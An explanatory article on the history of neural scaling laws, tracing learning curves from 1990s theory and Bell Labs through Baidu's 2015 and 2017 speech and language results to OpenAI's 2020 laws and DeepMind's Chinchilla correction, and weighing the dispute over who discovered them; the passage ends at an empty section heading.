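# Baidu's 2017 scaling results and the dispute over who discovered scaling laws

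## Learning curves before 2017, and the speech work at Baidu

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that predicts a neural network's error from its size, the amount of training data, or the amount of computation used to train it. The best-known examples come from a paper that OpenAI published in January 2020. But *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) had already shown that error falls along a predictable curve as training data grows. All nine authors worked for Baidu, the Chinese search company, and since late 2024 commentators, many of them Chinese, have argued that Baidu deserves credit for discovering scaling laws.

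When the AI company Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 published *百度最狠前员工* (2026), a profile of co-founder Dario Amodei that traced the idea of scaling laws to his speech recognition work at Baidu in 2014 and 2015. But physicists and statisticians were predicting learning curves in the early 1990s, and by 1993 engineers at Bell Labs were using them to decide which networks to train in full. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) dates the first power laws in simple settings to 1993 and begins the "modern era" with Baidu and OpenAI.

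### Learning curves and power laws

Psychologists drew learning curves long before machine learning existed. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) discusses Ebbinghaus's measurements of forgetting and Harter's study of people learning telegraph code, whose visible progress paused while they moved from letters to whole words. In machine learning, the term has a narrower meaning, a plot of a kind of model's error on unseen data against the amount of data used for training. Each point comes from a separate, finished training run. Hestness and colleagues add a footnote distinguishing this curve from a plot of error over the course of a single run.

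Learning curves often follow a power law, error = a·m^b, where m is the number of training examples, a is a constant, and the exponent b is negative. Suppose a classifier gets 20 percent of new cases wrong after training on 1,000 examples. If the exponent is −0.5, a hundred times as much data reduces the error to 2 percent. If it is −0.1, the same increase reduces the error only to about 12.6 percent. Halving the error takes four times the data in the first case and 1,024 times in the second. On logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line whose slope is the exponent, so a few points measured with small training sets are enough to draw the line and extend it.

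Real tasks usually have a floor below which more data cannot reduce the error, because some handwriting is illegible and some sentences could continue in several ways. The formula then becomes error = c + a·m^b, where c is the irreducible error. If the floor in the first example is 5 percent, only 15 of its 20 points can shrink. A hundredfold increase in data then leaves an error of 6.5 percent, and another hundredfold leaves 5.15. On logarithmic axes the curve bends toward the horizontal. Subtracting c would make it straight again, but nobody knows c in advance. The curve also levels off when a model is too small for its data, and its shape alone does not show which cause is responsible.

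*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a basic scaling law by this same formula, but allows model size or compute in place of m. It treats the law as a local description of experiments because slopes differ between regimes. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, considers the central question to be how to divide a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more data, a question that a learning curve alone cannot answer.

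### What theory predicted

Estimating a weighted coin's bias from the share of heads in m tosses gives the simplest learning curve, and it requires no neural network. If the coin is nearly fair, the typical error is about 5 percentage points after 100 tosses and half a point after 10,000. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of m, so the curve has an exponent of −0.5.

In the early 1990s several groups worked out how the error of a machine that learns to classify should fall as it sees more labeled examples. Amari, Fujita and Shinomoto (1992), in *Four Types of Learning Curves*, found that the exponent depends on how clean the labels are and how many settings of the machine would be correct. With perfect labels and a single correct setting, error falls as m^−1, where m is the number of examples. If a whole region of settings is correct, it falls faster, as m^−2. With noisy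 labels, a deterministic machine's error falls more slowly, as m^−0.5, while the error of a machine that itself answers at random, with the right probabilities, approaches a floor as m^−1.

Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, used methods from the physics of large collections of particles. They treated training as a random process with a temperature and calculated the average behavior of the networks it could produce. For networks whose weights and responses vary smoothly, error eventually follows an inverse power law in the number of training examples. Other networks can behave differently, and some jump abruptly from poor to perfect performance. The theory also gave an early account of how data relates to model size, implying that the number of examples a network needs should grow in proportion to its number of adjustable weights.

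Amari then proved a more general result in *A universal theorem on learning curves*. For any noiseless machine that sorts things into two classes, the average surprise at the next answer falls as d/m, where d is the number of adjustable parameters and m is the number of training examples. The exponent is −1 regardless of the machine's design. Kabashima and Shinomoto (1992), in *Learning Curves for Error Minimum and Maximum Likelihood Algorithms*, found a case with a fractional exponent, in which error approaches its floor as m^−2/3.

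These results apply to idealized problems with a very large number of examples. Other theoretical work put upper limits on error instead of estimating its average. It also produced power laws, but Hestness and colleagues judged its assumptions too strict for real applications and its limits often "loose or even vacuous". The exponents they measured, between −0.07 and −0.35, were smaller in magnitude than any of the theoretical ones. Theorists have not explained the difference, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) still lists what determines the exponent as an open question.

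### Forecasting at Bell Labs

In 1993, *Learning Curves*, by Cortes, Jackel and colleagues, put the theory to practical use. The five researchers, including the statistician Vladimir Vapnik, worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories and had more candidate designs for classifiers than they had computer time to train. They pointed out that the obvious shortcut, training every candidate on a small part of the data and keeping the best, can fail because learning curves cross. In their illustration, the design that performs best at 10,000 examples is no longer the best once the database holds more than 15,000.

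Their alternative was to forecast each curve, and they had a neat way around the unknown floor. Error on unseen data falls toward the floor as examples accumulate. Error on the training data rises toward the same floor, because a larger set is harder to fit. If both approach it at the same rate, then

test error = c + a·m^b

training error = c − a·m^b

The sum of the two is 2c, a constant, and their difference is 2a·m^b, a pure power law. On logarithmic axes, the sum is a horizontal line and the difference is a sloping straight line, so a few small training runs are enough to find the floor, the multiplier and the exponent.

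They tried this first on simple classifiers that separated the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, using runs on up to 2,560 examples to predict the results of larger runs. The harder test used a modified version of LeNet, a neural network for reading digits. Training it on the full database of 60,000 digits would take three weeks. From three smaller runs, they predicted that its error would be less than half that of the original LeNet. When they did the full training, the measured error agreed well with the prediction.

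Cortes and colleagues fitted a power law plus a constant to small training runs to decide whether a large one was worthwhile, which is most of what a modern developer wants from a scaling law. Their work was much narrower in scope. The networks all read digits, the final extrapolation covered a modest range, and the exponents stayed between −0.5 and −1, as Seung and colleagues had led them to expect. They also noticed that harder tasks had shallower curves as well as higher floors, which no theory explained. The Baidu researchers' survey of earlier work covers Amari, Seung and a later book by Vapnik, but it does not mention the Bell Labs paper.

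### A billion words, 300 million images

Banko and Brill, at Microsoft Research, wanted a better grammar checker. Before inventing a new algorithm, they tested how existing ones performed with more data, and reported the results in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001). The task was to choose between words that people confuse, such as "principle" and "principal". It needed no manual labeling, since any well-edited text already contains the right word.

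They trained four standard learning methods on up to a billion words, a thousand times the largest collection anyone had used for the problem. Accuracy, averaged over ten sets of confusable words, was still rising at a billion words. They called the curves "log-linear", meaning that each tenfold increase in data added about the same number of points to accuracy. They suggested that researchers reconsider how to divide time and money between algorithms and data.

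Sixteen years later, Google researchers described their results on images in similar terms. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) used 300 million pictures with automatically generated labels, about a fifth of which were wrong. ImageNet, the usual training set, held about one million pictures. The researchers trained a network on 10, 30, 100 and 300 million pictures, then adapted it to detect objects in photographs, and concluded that performance grows with the logarithm of the amount of training data. The extra data also helped larger networks more. On one detection benchmark, it raised the score of a 50-layer network by 1.87 points and that of a 152-layer network by 3.

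Hestness and colleagues, writing a few months later, found the logarithm curious and thought that the 2001 results looked like a power law. Logarithmic and power-law curves are hard to tell apart over a limited range. For example, if an error of 30 percent falls with an exponent of −0.1, three successive tenfold increases in data bring it to 23.8, 18.9 and 15.0 percent, in steps of 6.2, 4.9 and 3.9 points. With a little measurement noise, those results could look like a straight line on a plot of accuracy against the logarithm of the data. A straight line cannot continue indefinitely, because accuracy would eventually exceed 100 percent. The image result is also awkward to compare with a learning curve in the strict sense, which tracks error on the task the network was trained for, because Sun and colleagues measured a detection score after a second round of training.

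Banko and Brill also plotted how the size of the learned models grew with the amount of text. The Baidu researchers estimated from this plot that model size rose as the 0.72 power of the amount of data for two of the four methods. They found very little other experimental work on the relation between model size and data.

### The Silicon Valley AI Lab and Deep Speech 2

On May 16, 2014, Baidu announced a new research and development center in Sunnyvale, California, and named Andrew Ng its chief scientist (Baidu, 2014). Ng taught at Stanford and had founded Google's deep learning team. He took charge of two labs in Beijing and the Silicon Valley AI Lab (SVAIL) in California. According to MIT Technology Review's *A Chinese Internet Giant Starts to Dream* (2014), the company planned to spend $300 million over five years on SVAIL and a neighboring development office, and Ng wanted 70 researchers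 and engineers there by the end of 2015. Adam Coates, who had worked with Ng at Stanford, ran the lab day to day.

Their long-term aim was software that learns without labeled examples, but their first job was to make experiments faster. Training a new speech recognition model could take a week or more, and Ng hoped to halve that. Coates had already led a Stanford team that used ordinary graphics chips to roughly match a famous Google network for $20,000, a fiftieth of the cost. Cheaper training lets a lab afford to train the same network many times on different amounts of data, which a learning curve requires.

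SVAIL did this for speech in *Deep Speech 2* (2015), which describes a system for recognizing English and Mandarin. The English training set had 11,940 hours of labeled recordings, most of them Baidu's own. The researchers drew random samples of it, trained a network on each, and measured the word error rate, roughly the number of mistakes per hundred words, on ordinary and noisy speech.

| Hours of training speech | Error on ordinary speech (%) | Error on noisy speech (%) |
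|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.23 | 50.97 |
| 1,200 | 13.80 | 22.99 |
| 2,400 | 11.65 | 20.41 |
| 6,000 | 9.51 | 15.90 |
| 12,000 | 8.46 | 13.59 |

Deep Speech 2, which Baidu published two years before the 2017 paper, reported that error "decreases with a power law", by about 40 percent for every tenfold increase in data. This corresponds to an exponent of about −0.22. Baidu's researchers inferred that more labeled speech would keep improving the system.

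The fit is looser than the sentence suggests. On ordinary speech, the first tenfold increase in data cut the error by 53 percent and the second by 39 percent, giving exponents of about −0.33 and −0.21. Between 6,000 and 12,000 hours the slope is shallower still, near −0.17. The curve would flatten this way if the error followed a power law with a floor, or if the network was becoming too small for the data. The second explanation is plausible because every run used the same network, with 68 million parameters. Five points are too few to decide between the two, and the researchers did not fit a floor.

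*Deep Speech 2* varied the size of the network in a separate test. On ordinary speech, the error rate of one type of network fell from 10.59 percent at 18 million parameters to 7.78 percent at 100 million. The paper fitted no formula to those figures and did not increase data and model size together. 虎嗅网 describes accuracy rising along a smooth curve as model, data and computing power grew in step, but that experiment is not in the paper.

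## What Baidu measured in 2017

Deep Speech 2 used the same network for every amount of data, so it could not show whether the error was leveling off because the network was too small. Hestness and colleagues instead searched for the best network size for each amount of data, in translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition. This took roughly 50 years of GPU time in total, and the longest single training runs took six weeks.

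### The procedure

For each task, the researchers picked a network that held, or had recently held, the best published result on a large dataset. They counted a dataset as large if a hundredth or a thousandth of it was still enough for useful experiments. After reproducing the published result, they removed weight decay and similar techniques that restrict how closely a network fits its training data, so that the network's size would be the main limit on what it could learn.

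The Baidu researchers shuffled the training data and cut it into subsets, or shards, each about twice as large as the last (0.1 percent of the data, 0.2 percent, 0.4 percent and so on). They scored every model on the same validation set, which shared no examples with any shard.

The Baidu researchers trained networks with different numbers of layers and units on the smallest shard and kept the one with the lowest validation error. They used its size to project what size would suit the next shard, then trained new candidates and kept the best again. In most cases they also varied the batch size (how many examples the network sees before each adjustment) and the learning rate (how large each adjustment is). The learning curve plots the best network's error for each shard against the shard's size.

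In the translation experiments, the exponent depended heavily on whether the researchers searched for the best model size. They first trained two networks of fixed size on German-to-English translation, one with 17 million parameters and one with 48 million. Both error curves leveled off, and a power law plus a constant fitted them closely, with exponents of −0.360 and −0.300. When the researchers instead chose the best size for each shard, the straight part of the curve was longer and its exponent was only about −0.128. The fixed-size exponents describe how quickly the error approached the floor set by each network's limited capacity, and don't mean that the small networks learned faster.

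### What the exponents mean

| Task | Measure of error | Exponent | Reduction in error from 10 times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, words | Loss | −0.066 | 14% | 36,000 times |
| Language model, characters | Loss | −0.094 | 19% | 1,600 times |
| Translation | Wrong tokens | −0.128 | 26% | 225 times |
| Speech recognition | Wrong characters | −0.299 | 50% | 10 times |
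| ImageNet pictures | Wrong first guess | −0.309 | 51% | 9 times |

The last two columns follow from the exponents, assuming the power law continues to hold. For word models, 10^−0.066 is 0.86, so training on ten times as much text reduces the loss to 86 percent of its previous value.

Because loss is a logarithm, a small percentage cut in loss can mean a much larger percentage gain in the probability a model gives the correct next word. At a loss of 4.0, that probability is typically 1.8 percent. Cutting the loss by 14 percent, to 3.44, raises it to 3.2 percent.

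The exponent also depends on the error measure, which makes tasks harder to compare. Hestness and colleagues scored their ImageNet models in three ways. The exponent was −0.309 for the share of pictures where the first guess was wrong, −0.488 for the share where all five top guesses were wrong, and −0.350 for the loss. Part of the gap between language and image models in the table could therefore come from measuring language models by loss and image models by wrong answers, though the image models improved far faster even when both are measured by loss.

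### Better designs, same slope

In its announcement of the paper, which ETF Trends republished, Baidu said the most surprising finding was that, within a task, changing the architecture or the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) moved the learning curve up or down but did not change its slope.

The clearest test came from the word models, most of which were LSTMs, networks that process text one word at a time and retain information from earlier words. Versions with two and four layers had nearly the same exponent, although the deeper one was about 1.5 percent less accurate throughout. A recurrent highway network, which does several processing steps per word, had a similar exponent. The main text puts all these exponents within 1 percent of −0.0656, but the appendix lists −0.070 for the highway network. For character models, the optimizer Adam gave about 5 percent lower loss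 than plain stochastic gradient descent, but the exponents were nearly equal, at −0.095 and −0.094. Two quite different speech networks had exponents of −0.299 and −0.296.

If the lines are parallel, an improvement in design is worth the same multiple of data at every scale. Adam's 5 percent improvement would be worth about 1.7 times as much text whether the dataset is small or large. A lab could also compare designs on small datasets and trust that the best one would remain the best on large ones. Cortes and colleagues had warned against this shortcut at Bell Labs because their classifiers' curves crossed.

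The evidence for parallel lines was thin, though. It came from comparisons of recurrent networks on three tasks. The researchers tested only one design for translation and only ResNets, which have shortcut connections between layers, for images. They did not test the Transformer, which Google researchers had introduced that June and which later displaced LSTMs in language modeling.

It nevertheless became common to assume that architecture changes only the constants in a scaling law, not the exponent. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) calls this conventional wisdom and cites the Baidu paper for it. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue that generic mechanisms determine current language models' scaling exponents for training time, model size and compute, regardless of most details of data and design.

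The move from LSTMs to Transformers is a counterexample. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easier target loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Parallel lines would have given the same ratio at both targets. The choice between Adam and stochastic gradient descent showed no such trend, which agrees with Baidu's result for character models. Other optimizers may behave differently. In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain (2026) measured an exponent of about 0.31 for one advanced method and 0.12 for ordinary gradient descent. However, they used a simplified regression problem and leave open whether the difference carries over to large language models.

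Baidu's finding therefore holds up reasonably well for modest changes to a network and fails for the most important change of architecture since.

### How large the model should be

The search at each shard also showed how the best model size grew with the amount of data. This second curve was roughly a power law too, with an exponent between 0 and 1. The exponent was about 0.69 for two-layer LSTMs and highway networks trained on words, so ten times as much text called for about five times as many parameters, and the number of words per parameter roughly doubled.

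Hestness and colleagues had expected exponents between 0.5 and 1 for the growth of model size with data. Theoretical estimates of how much a network can store suggested the lower limit. The upper limit is more intuitive, since a model that grew faster than its data could simply store a copy of the data instead.

These exponents varied more than the slopes of the learning curves did. The exponent was 0.78 for four-layer LSTMs but only 0.57 for ResNets. For the character models, it was 0.78 with stochastic gradient descent and 0.92 with Adam, and the models trained with Adam also needed 8 to 11 times as many parameters. The choice of optimizer thus had a large effect on the best model size, although it barely changed the slope of the learning curve.

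The best model size is also hard to measure precisely. *Have a Larger Cake and Eat it Faster Too*, a short companion paper by Ardalani, Hestness and Diamos, found that once a model was large enough for its data, making it larger hardly changed the lowest loss it reached. Because a broad range of sizes was almost equally good, small differences between runs could move the apparent optimum a long way.

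Baidu's researchers defined the best model as the one with the lowest validation error on a given shard, regardless of how much compute it took to train. This definition matters for the later dispute because OpenAI and DeepMind studied a different question, how to split a fixed amount of compute between parameters and data. Both lines of work produced a rule for growing models with data, but Baidu's exponent of 0.69 does not describe that split.

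### Where the straight line ends

Hestness and colleagues summarized their results in a sketch with three regions. With very little data, a model does no better than guessing. With more data, its error falls as a power law. Eventually the error levels off at an irreducible level, which is partly due to wrong labels.

The researchers saw the first region clearly on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. With fewer than about 25 pictures per category, their networks got nearly 99.9 percent of new pictures wrong, the rate expected from random guessing. A lab extrapolating from those runs would conclude that more data made no difference. The last region was mostly conjecture, because the researchers confirmed the error floor on toy problems but none of their real tasks reached it.

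Baidu's curves did bend on the largest shards, because large networks became harder to train well and some ran out of GPU memory. On the Billion Word dataset, a standard collection of English text, the word models left the trend at 10 percent of the data and the character models at 2 percent. The researchers took each departure as a sign of poor settings and searched harder for better ones. Larger batches and higher learning rates usually closed much of the gap, and the tuned word models ended up on the trend line or just above it.

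This tuning is sensible engineering, but it weakens the test. The researchers tuned hardest where the results disagreed with the power law, and a real bend in the curve would have looked the same at first. The recovered points show that the lower error was achievable, but not that the straight line continues beyond the largest shards.

Several of the numbers are less well supported than their three decimal places suggest. The translation exponent of −0.128 is a projection, because the best-fit curve drifted away from a straight line. For speech, the researchers tried too few model sizes to produce a reliable size curve. They showed instead that a model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. The largest speech network they trained had 193 million parameters.

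Baidu's researchers discussed compute at length but never plotted error against it. Their results imply that cutting a word model's loss by 14 percent takes ten times the text and five times the parameters, which means about fifty times the arithmetic for one pass through the data.

### What Baidu wanted the curves for

The paper presents scaling as a lower-risk complement to searching for new architectures, which it says often depends on "unreliable epiphany". A company that knew its learning curve could estimate, before paying for data and computing, how much of each a given improvement would require.

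The curves could also help engineers find mistakes. If a model trained on more data did worse than the curve predicted, something was probably wrong with its settings, its starting values or the data. Engineers could also test new designs with less compute by using small datasets, provided these were large enough for a model to do better than guessing. Hestness and colleagues could not check this in advance, and they had seen badly configured models do no better than guessing on datasets that should have been large enough.

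Hardware designers could also use the curves to estimate how much accuracy would improve if a faster chip let developers train larger models on more data. The researchers suggested that the speed gained from low-precision arithmetic might make up for a loss of up to 20 percent in accuracy in this way. Their own exponents make this plausible for some tasks and doubtful for others, since making up for a 20 percent higher error takes less than twice as much data for images but about 16 times as much for word models.

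Ardalani and colleagues extended the hardware argument by finding that larger models reached their lowest loss in fewer training steps, which they believed they were the first to observe. If hardware could keep the time per step from rising too quickly, a larger model would finish training sooner than a smaller one. In a September 2018 conference talk in San Francisco, *Your deep learning applications want scale (and how you can support them)*, Hestness (2018) said that training time stays roughly constant as models grow.

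### Early readers

Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, covered the paper in his newsletter on December 25, 2017, within weeks of its release. Clark (2017), in *Why Uber is betting on evolution*, called it "the beginnings of a theory" for deep learning and a further sign that compute would become as strategic as data. He thought the result was useful but still needed experimental validation. His coverage is evidence that at least one person at OpenAI knew of the Baidu results more than two years before OpenAI published its own.

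In March 2018 the computer scientist Adrian Colyer wrote about the Baidu paper on his blog, *The Morning Paper*. He called it "a really wonderful study" that could affect company strategy. He compared its advice to find a model that suits the problem and then scale it with a startup's approach. Colyer originally wrote that more data puts a developer on an exponential path of improvement, but he corrected the sentence after a reader objected that a power law gives diminishing returns.

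Clark and Colyer both focused on the paper's value for predicting how much models would improve with more data and computing power, which is how Baidu had presented it. Neither treated it as a plan for building much larger language models.

### The 2019 follow-up

Three of the nine authors then used the curves to forecast how much data and how large a model it would take to reach ambitious accuracy targets, some of them taken from experts in each field. Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos presented this work, *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, at a conference on parallel programming in February 2019.

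The calculation uses the power law to find how much more data is needed to reach a target error rate. The best image classifiers got 19.4 percent of ImageNet pictures wrong, and the target was 5 percent. With an exponent of −0.309, the data must grow by a factor of (5/19.4)^(1/−0.309), or about 80. The size curve then gives the number of parameters needed to fit that much data.

| Task | Current error and target | More data | Larger model | Parameters | One pass through the data on one chip |
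|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word models | 3.37 to 2.48 (loss) | 100 times | 23 times | 23.8 billion | 84 years |
| Character models | 1.30 to 0.70 (bits per character) | 971 times | 456 times | 146 billion | 9,600 years |
| Translation | 28% to 12% | 750 times | 90 times | 18.9 billion | 44 years |
| Speech | 9.5% to 4% | 33 times | 6.6 times | 727 million | 93 days |
| Images | 19.4% to 5% | 81 times | 12 times | 732 million | 84 days |

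The speech figures are slightly inconsistent, since the published exponent and target imply about 19 times as much data, not 33. A larger problem is that the formula sets no lower limit on error. The targets for language models were close to Claude Shannon's 1951 estimates of how predictable English can be, which is where the 2017 sketch shows the curve flattening. Reaching the targets could therefore take much more data than the formula predicts, or be impossible.

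The researchers estimated training time by counting arithmetic operations. For each word, a word model uses about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters, for a total of about six. OpenAI used the same factor of six a year later. Baidu's researchers used it to plan hardware for a chosen accuracy, but not to find the most accurate model for a given amount of compute.

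They worked through one case in detail, estimating that the word model, with a more efficient LSTM, would take about a week to make one pass through the data on 2,048 chips. The chips would run at only 14.5 percent of their arithmetic capacity. Memory was the main obstacle, since the language and translation models needed 8 to 100 times as much as a chip then had. They urged manufacturers to add memory and larger caches to support recurrent networks.

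Language modeling soon moved to Transformers, so the advice about recurrent networks quickly became outdated. Hestness and colleagues' forecast that models would reach hundreds of billions of parameters was more accurate. In 2020 OpenAI trained GPT-3, a Transformer with 175 billion parameters.

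## What OpenAI added in 2020 and DeepMind in 2022

Baidu's curves for error and best model size do not give the error of a model that is too small or too large for its data. A developer needs that figure to decide whether to spend a limited budget on a bigger model or on more training. Three groups worked out this error between 2019 and 2022.

### One formula for model size and data

In September 2019, Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted a single formula that gives the error from both model size and the amount of data, in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*. They used six image datasets and three text datasets, repeatedly halving the data and changing model size by factors of four, to get 42 to 49 combinations of model size and data for each dataset.

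When they kept the model the same and added data, the error fell as a power law and then leveled off at a height that depended on the model's size. The same thing happened when they kept the data the same and enlarged the model. The simplest formula with both properties is

error = a·n^−α + b·m^−β + c

where n is the amount of data, m is the number of parameters and c is the irreducible error. They added a correction for very small models and datasets, where a model does no better than guessing. Using only models with up to a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the data, they predicted the error of larger runs on ImageNet and on Wikipedia text to within 5 percent on average.

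Rosenfeld and colleagues called the Baidu paper the work most relevant to theirs, but said it gave no way to predict a given model's performance. They also said Baidu had needed a resource-intensive search to find the best model at large scale. Both criticisms are fair. Hestness and colleagues had fitted separate error floors for two sizes of translation model, but had no rule for the sizes in between.

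Rosenfeld's group kept the learning rate and other settings the same at every scale instead of searching for the best ones each time. This saved a lot of computing, at the risk that the settings would suit some sizes better than others. Their largest language model had only 41 million parameters.

### OpenAI's three laws

In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues studied language alone, on a much larger scale, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained Transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on up to 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They found that a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, follows a separate power law in the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the amount of computation, as long as the other two don't limit performance.

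| Quantity | Exponent | Reduction in loss from 10 times as much | Range, in powers of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | −0.076 | 16% | 6 |
| Data (D) | −0.095 | 20% | just over 2 |
| Compute (C) | −0.050 | 11% | 8 |

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" reports in its abstract trends over "more than seven orders of magnitude", which can only refer to compute. The range of dataset sizes was similar to Baidu's.

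The data law is also the closest to Baidu's results. Its exponent of −0.095 almost equals the −0.094 that Baidu measured for character models, although Baidu's word models had −0.066. The match may be a coincidence, because the text, the networks and the procedure all differed. OpenAI trained a single design with about 700 million parameters on different amounts of text and stopped each run when the loss on unseen text no longer fell, whereas Baidu searched for the best model for each amount. Still, both labs found that language models improve slowly and predictably with more text, and neither reached a point where more text stopped helping.

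The Baidu paper had no equivalent of the laws for parameters and compute. Kaplan and colleagues also showed that a Transformer's shape has little effect on its loss if its parameter count stays the same. A wide model with 6 layers came within 3 percent of the loss of a narrow one with 48.

### Large models, stopped early

With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a small model for many steps or a large one for fewer. OpenAI's researchers fitted a formula for loss as a function of model size and training steps, then found the model size with the lowest loss for each amount of compute, C. The best size grew as C^0.73 and the amount of data as C^0.27, so a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text.

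The rule also means stopping while the model is still improving, with its loss about 10 percent above where it would eventually settle. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that researchers typically trained to within about 2 percent of that level. They calculated that stopping at 10 percent instead would reach the same loss with 2.7 times as many parameters and 65 percent less compute, and wrote that "big models may be more important than big data."

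*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that this advice seems to contradict the exponents, since loss falls faster with data than with parameters. But when parameters and data share a compute budget, the one with the weaker effect on loss has to grow more to keep up. This explains only part of why the advice favors larger models. With OpenAI's exponents for parameters and data, its own formula combining the two gives a best model size that grows as about C^0.56. The steeper exponent of 0.73 came from its formula for training steps.

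Kaplan and colleagues noticed a related problem. If data grows as slowly as they advised, the compute law eventually predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. The two predictions cross at very roughly a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, so at least one of the laws must fail at or before that point.

### What OpenAI wrote about Baidu

The Baidu paper comes up only once in the main text of OpenAI's paper, under related work near the end. Kaplan and colleagues credit two papers from 2001, including Banko and Brill's, with finding power laws between performance and the amount of data. They then cite the Baidu paper and its 2019 follow-up as more recent studies of the scaling between model size and data size, and call that work "perhaps the closest to ours in the literature". They note that the 2017 paper "found super-linear scaling of dataset size with model size", whereas OpenAI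 found sub-linear scaling.

OpenAI's 2020 paper cites Baidu's work on model size but leaves out its main result, that error follows a power law in the amount of training data in four fields. A reader who knew only OpenAI's paper would think that the law for data dated from 2001 and that Baidu had studied something else.

Baidu's exponent of 0.69 means that a model ten times as large is the best choice only when there is about 28 times as much data. OpenAI's figure for the same increase in model size is 5.5 times as much data. But Baidu was measuring which model size does best on a given dataset, while OpenAI was measuring how much data a given model needs to keep a shortage of data from noticeably hurting its performance.

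OpenAI's researchers thank Jack Clark, among others, for discussions and feedback on drafts. Clark had written about the Baidu paper in December 2017. The researchers also cite Rosenfeld's formula as similar to their own and say in a footnote that it appeared after they had completed their work.

### DeepMind's correction

Developers followed OpenAI's advice. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two for each of its 175 billion parameters. DeepMind, Google's AI lab, trained the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on the same number of tokens. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, March 2022) concluded that such models were far too large for the compute used to train them.

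They trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best split between size and data in three ways:

- They trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and, for every amount of compute, picked out the run with the lowest loss. The best size grew as C^0.50.
- They chose nine compute budgets and spent each on models of many sizes. Plotted against size, the final losses formed a valley, and the bottom of the valley moved as C^0.49.
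- They fitted a formula to all the final losses and calculated the best split from it, which gave C^0.46.

All three estimates mean that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. The formula was

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the irreducible error, the second term is the penalty for a model that is too small, and the third is the penalty for too little training.

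Gopher's developers, for example, put much of their compute into making the model large, although limited data added more to its predicted loss. With 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, Gopher has a size penalty of 0.05 and a data penalty of 0.25, for a predicted loss of 1.99. A model a quarter of the size takes about the same compute to train on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its size penalty rises to 0.08, but its data penalty falls to 0.16, and the predicted loss is 1.94.

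Hoffmann and colleagues then trained that smaller model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it answered 67.6 percent correctly against Gopher's 60.0, and it did better in 51 of the subjects. On BIG-bench, a varied collection of harder tasks, it scored 65.1 percent against 54.4. The comparison is imperfect because Chinchilla also had a better optimizer and DeepMind could afford only two runs of this size. DeepMind also compared the two labs' rules directly in a smaller test. For the same compute, the best model size was about 4.7 billion parameters under OpenAI's rule and about 2.8 billion under DeepMind's. DeepMind trained both models, and the smaller one ended with the lower loss.

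In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues tried to reproduce DeepMind's fitted formula and found that the fitting procedure had stopped too early. According to Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧*, this happened because the procedure averaged the errors across runs instead of adding them up. DeepMind's researchers acknowledged the mistake, as *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* (2026) recounts, and the corrected fit agrees better with the other two methods. The published constants are therefore slightly off, but the correction strengthens the case for scaling parameters and data together.

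Hoffmann and colleagues credit OpenAI with first showing a predictable relationship "between model size and loss over many orders of magnitude". This narrow claim doesn't conflict with Baidu's, which concerned data. But they cite neither the Baidu paper nor Rosenfeld's. Their formula has the same form as the simple one that Rosenfeld's group had published two and a half years earlier. Hoffmann's group derived it from a standard way of breaking down error in statistics, so they may well have arrived at it independently.

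### A hundred times the compute

The two labs' rules differ widely on how a developer should divide a hundredfold increase in compute between parameters (N) and data (D). Baidu's exponent for word models can be used as a third rule if compute is proportional to N·D. Since N grows as D^0.69, compute grows as D^1.69, and a hundredfold increase allows about 15 times the data and 6.5 times the parameters.

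| Rule | Parameters | Data |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2020) | 29 times | 3.5 times |
| DeepMind (2022) | 10 times | 10 times |
| Baidu's exponent of 0.69, read as a rule | 6.5 times | 15 times |

The last row is only an illustration, since Baidu's researchers never proposed such a rule. On this reading, Baidu was closer than OpenAI to DeepMind's answer and erred in the opposite direction. Using the exponent of 0.92 that Baidu measured for character models trained with Adam gives 9 times the parameters and 11 times the data, almost exactly DeepMind's result.

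Baidu's results do not show that it anticipated Chinchilla, because its search put no limit on compute. Hestness and colleagues could train a model on the same text repeatedly for as long as it kept improving, while N·D counts only a single pass. A lab with a fixed compute budget might do better with a smaller model and more text, or a larger model and less, and Baidu's experiments did not compare those options. The exponents also varied so much with the network and optimizer that one of them was likely to be close to any plausible answer.

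### Why OpenAI and DeepMind disagreed

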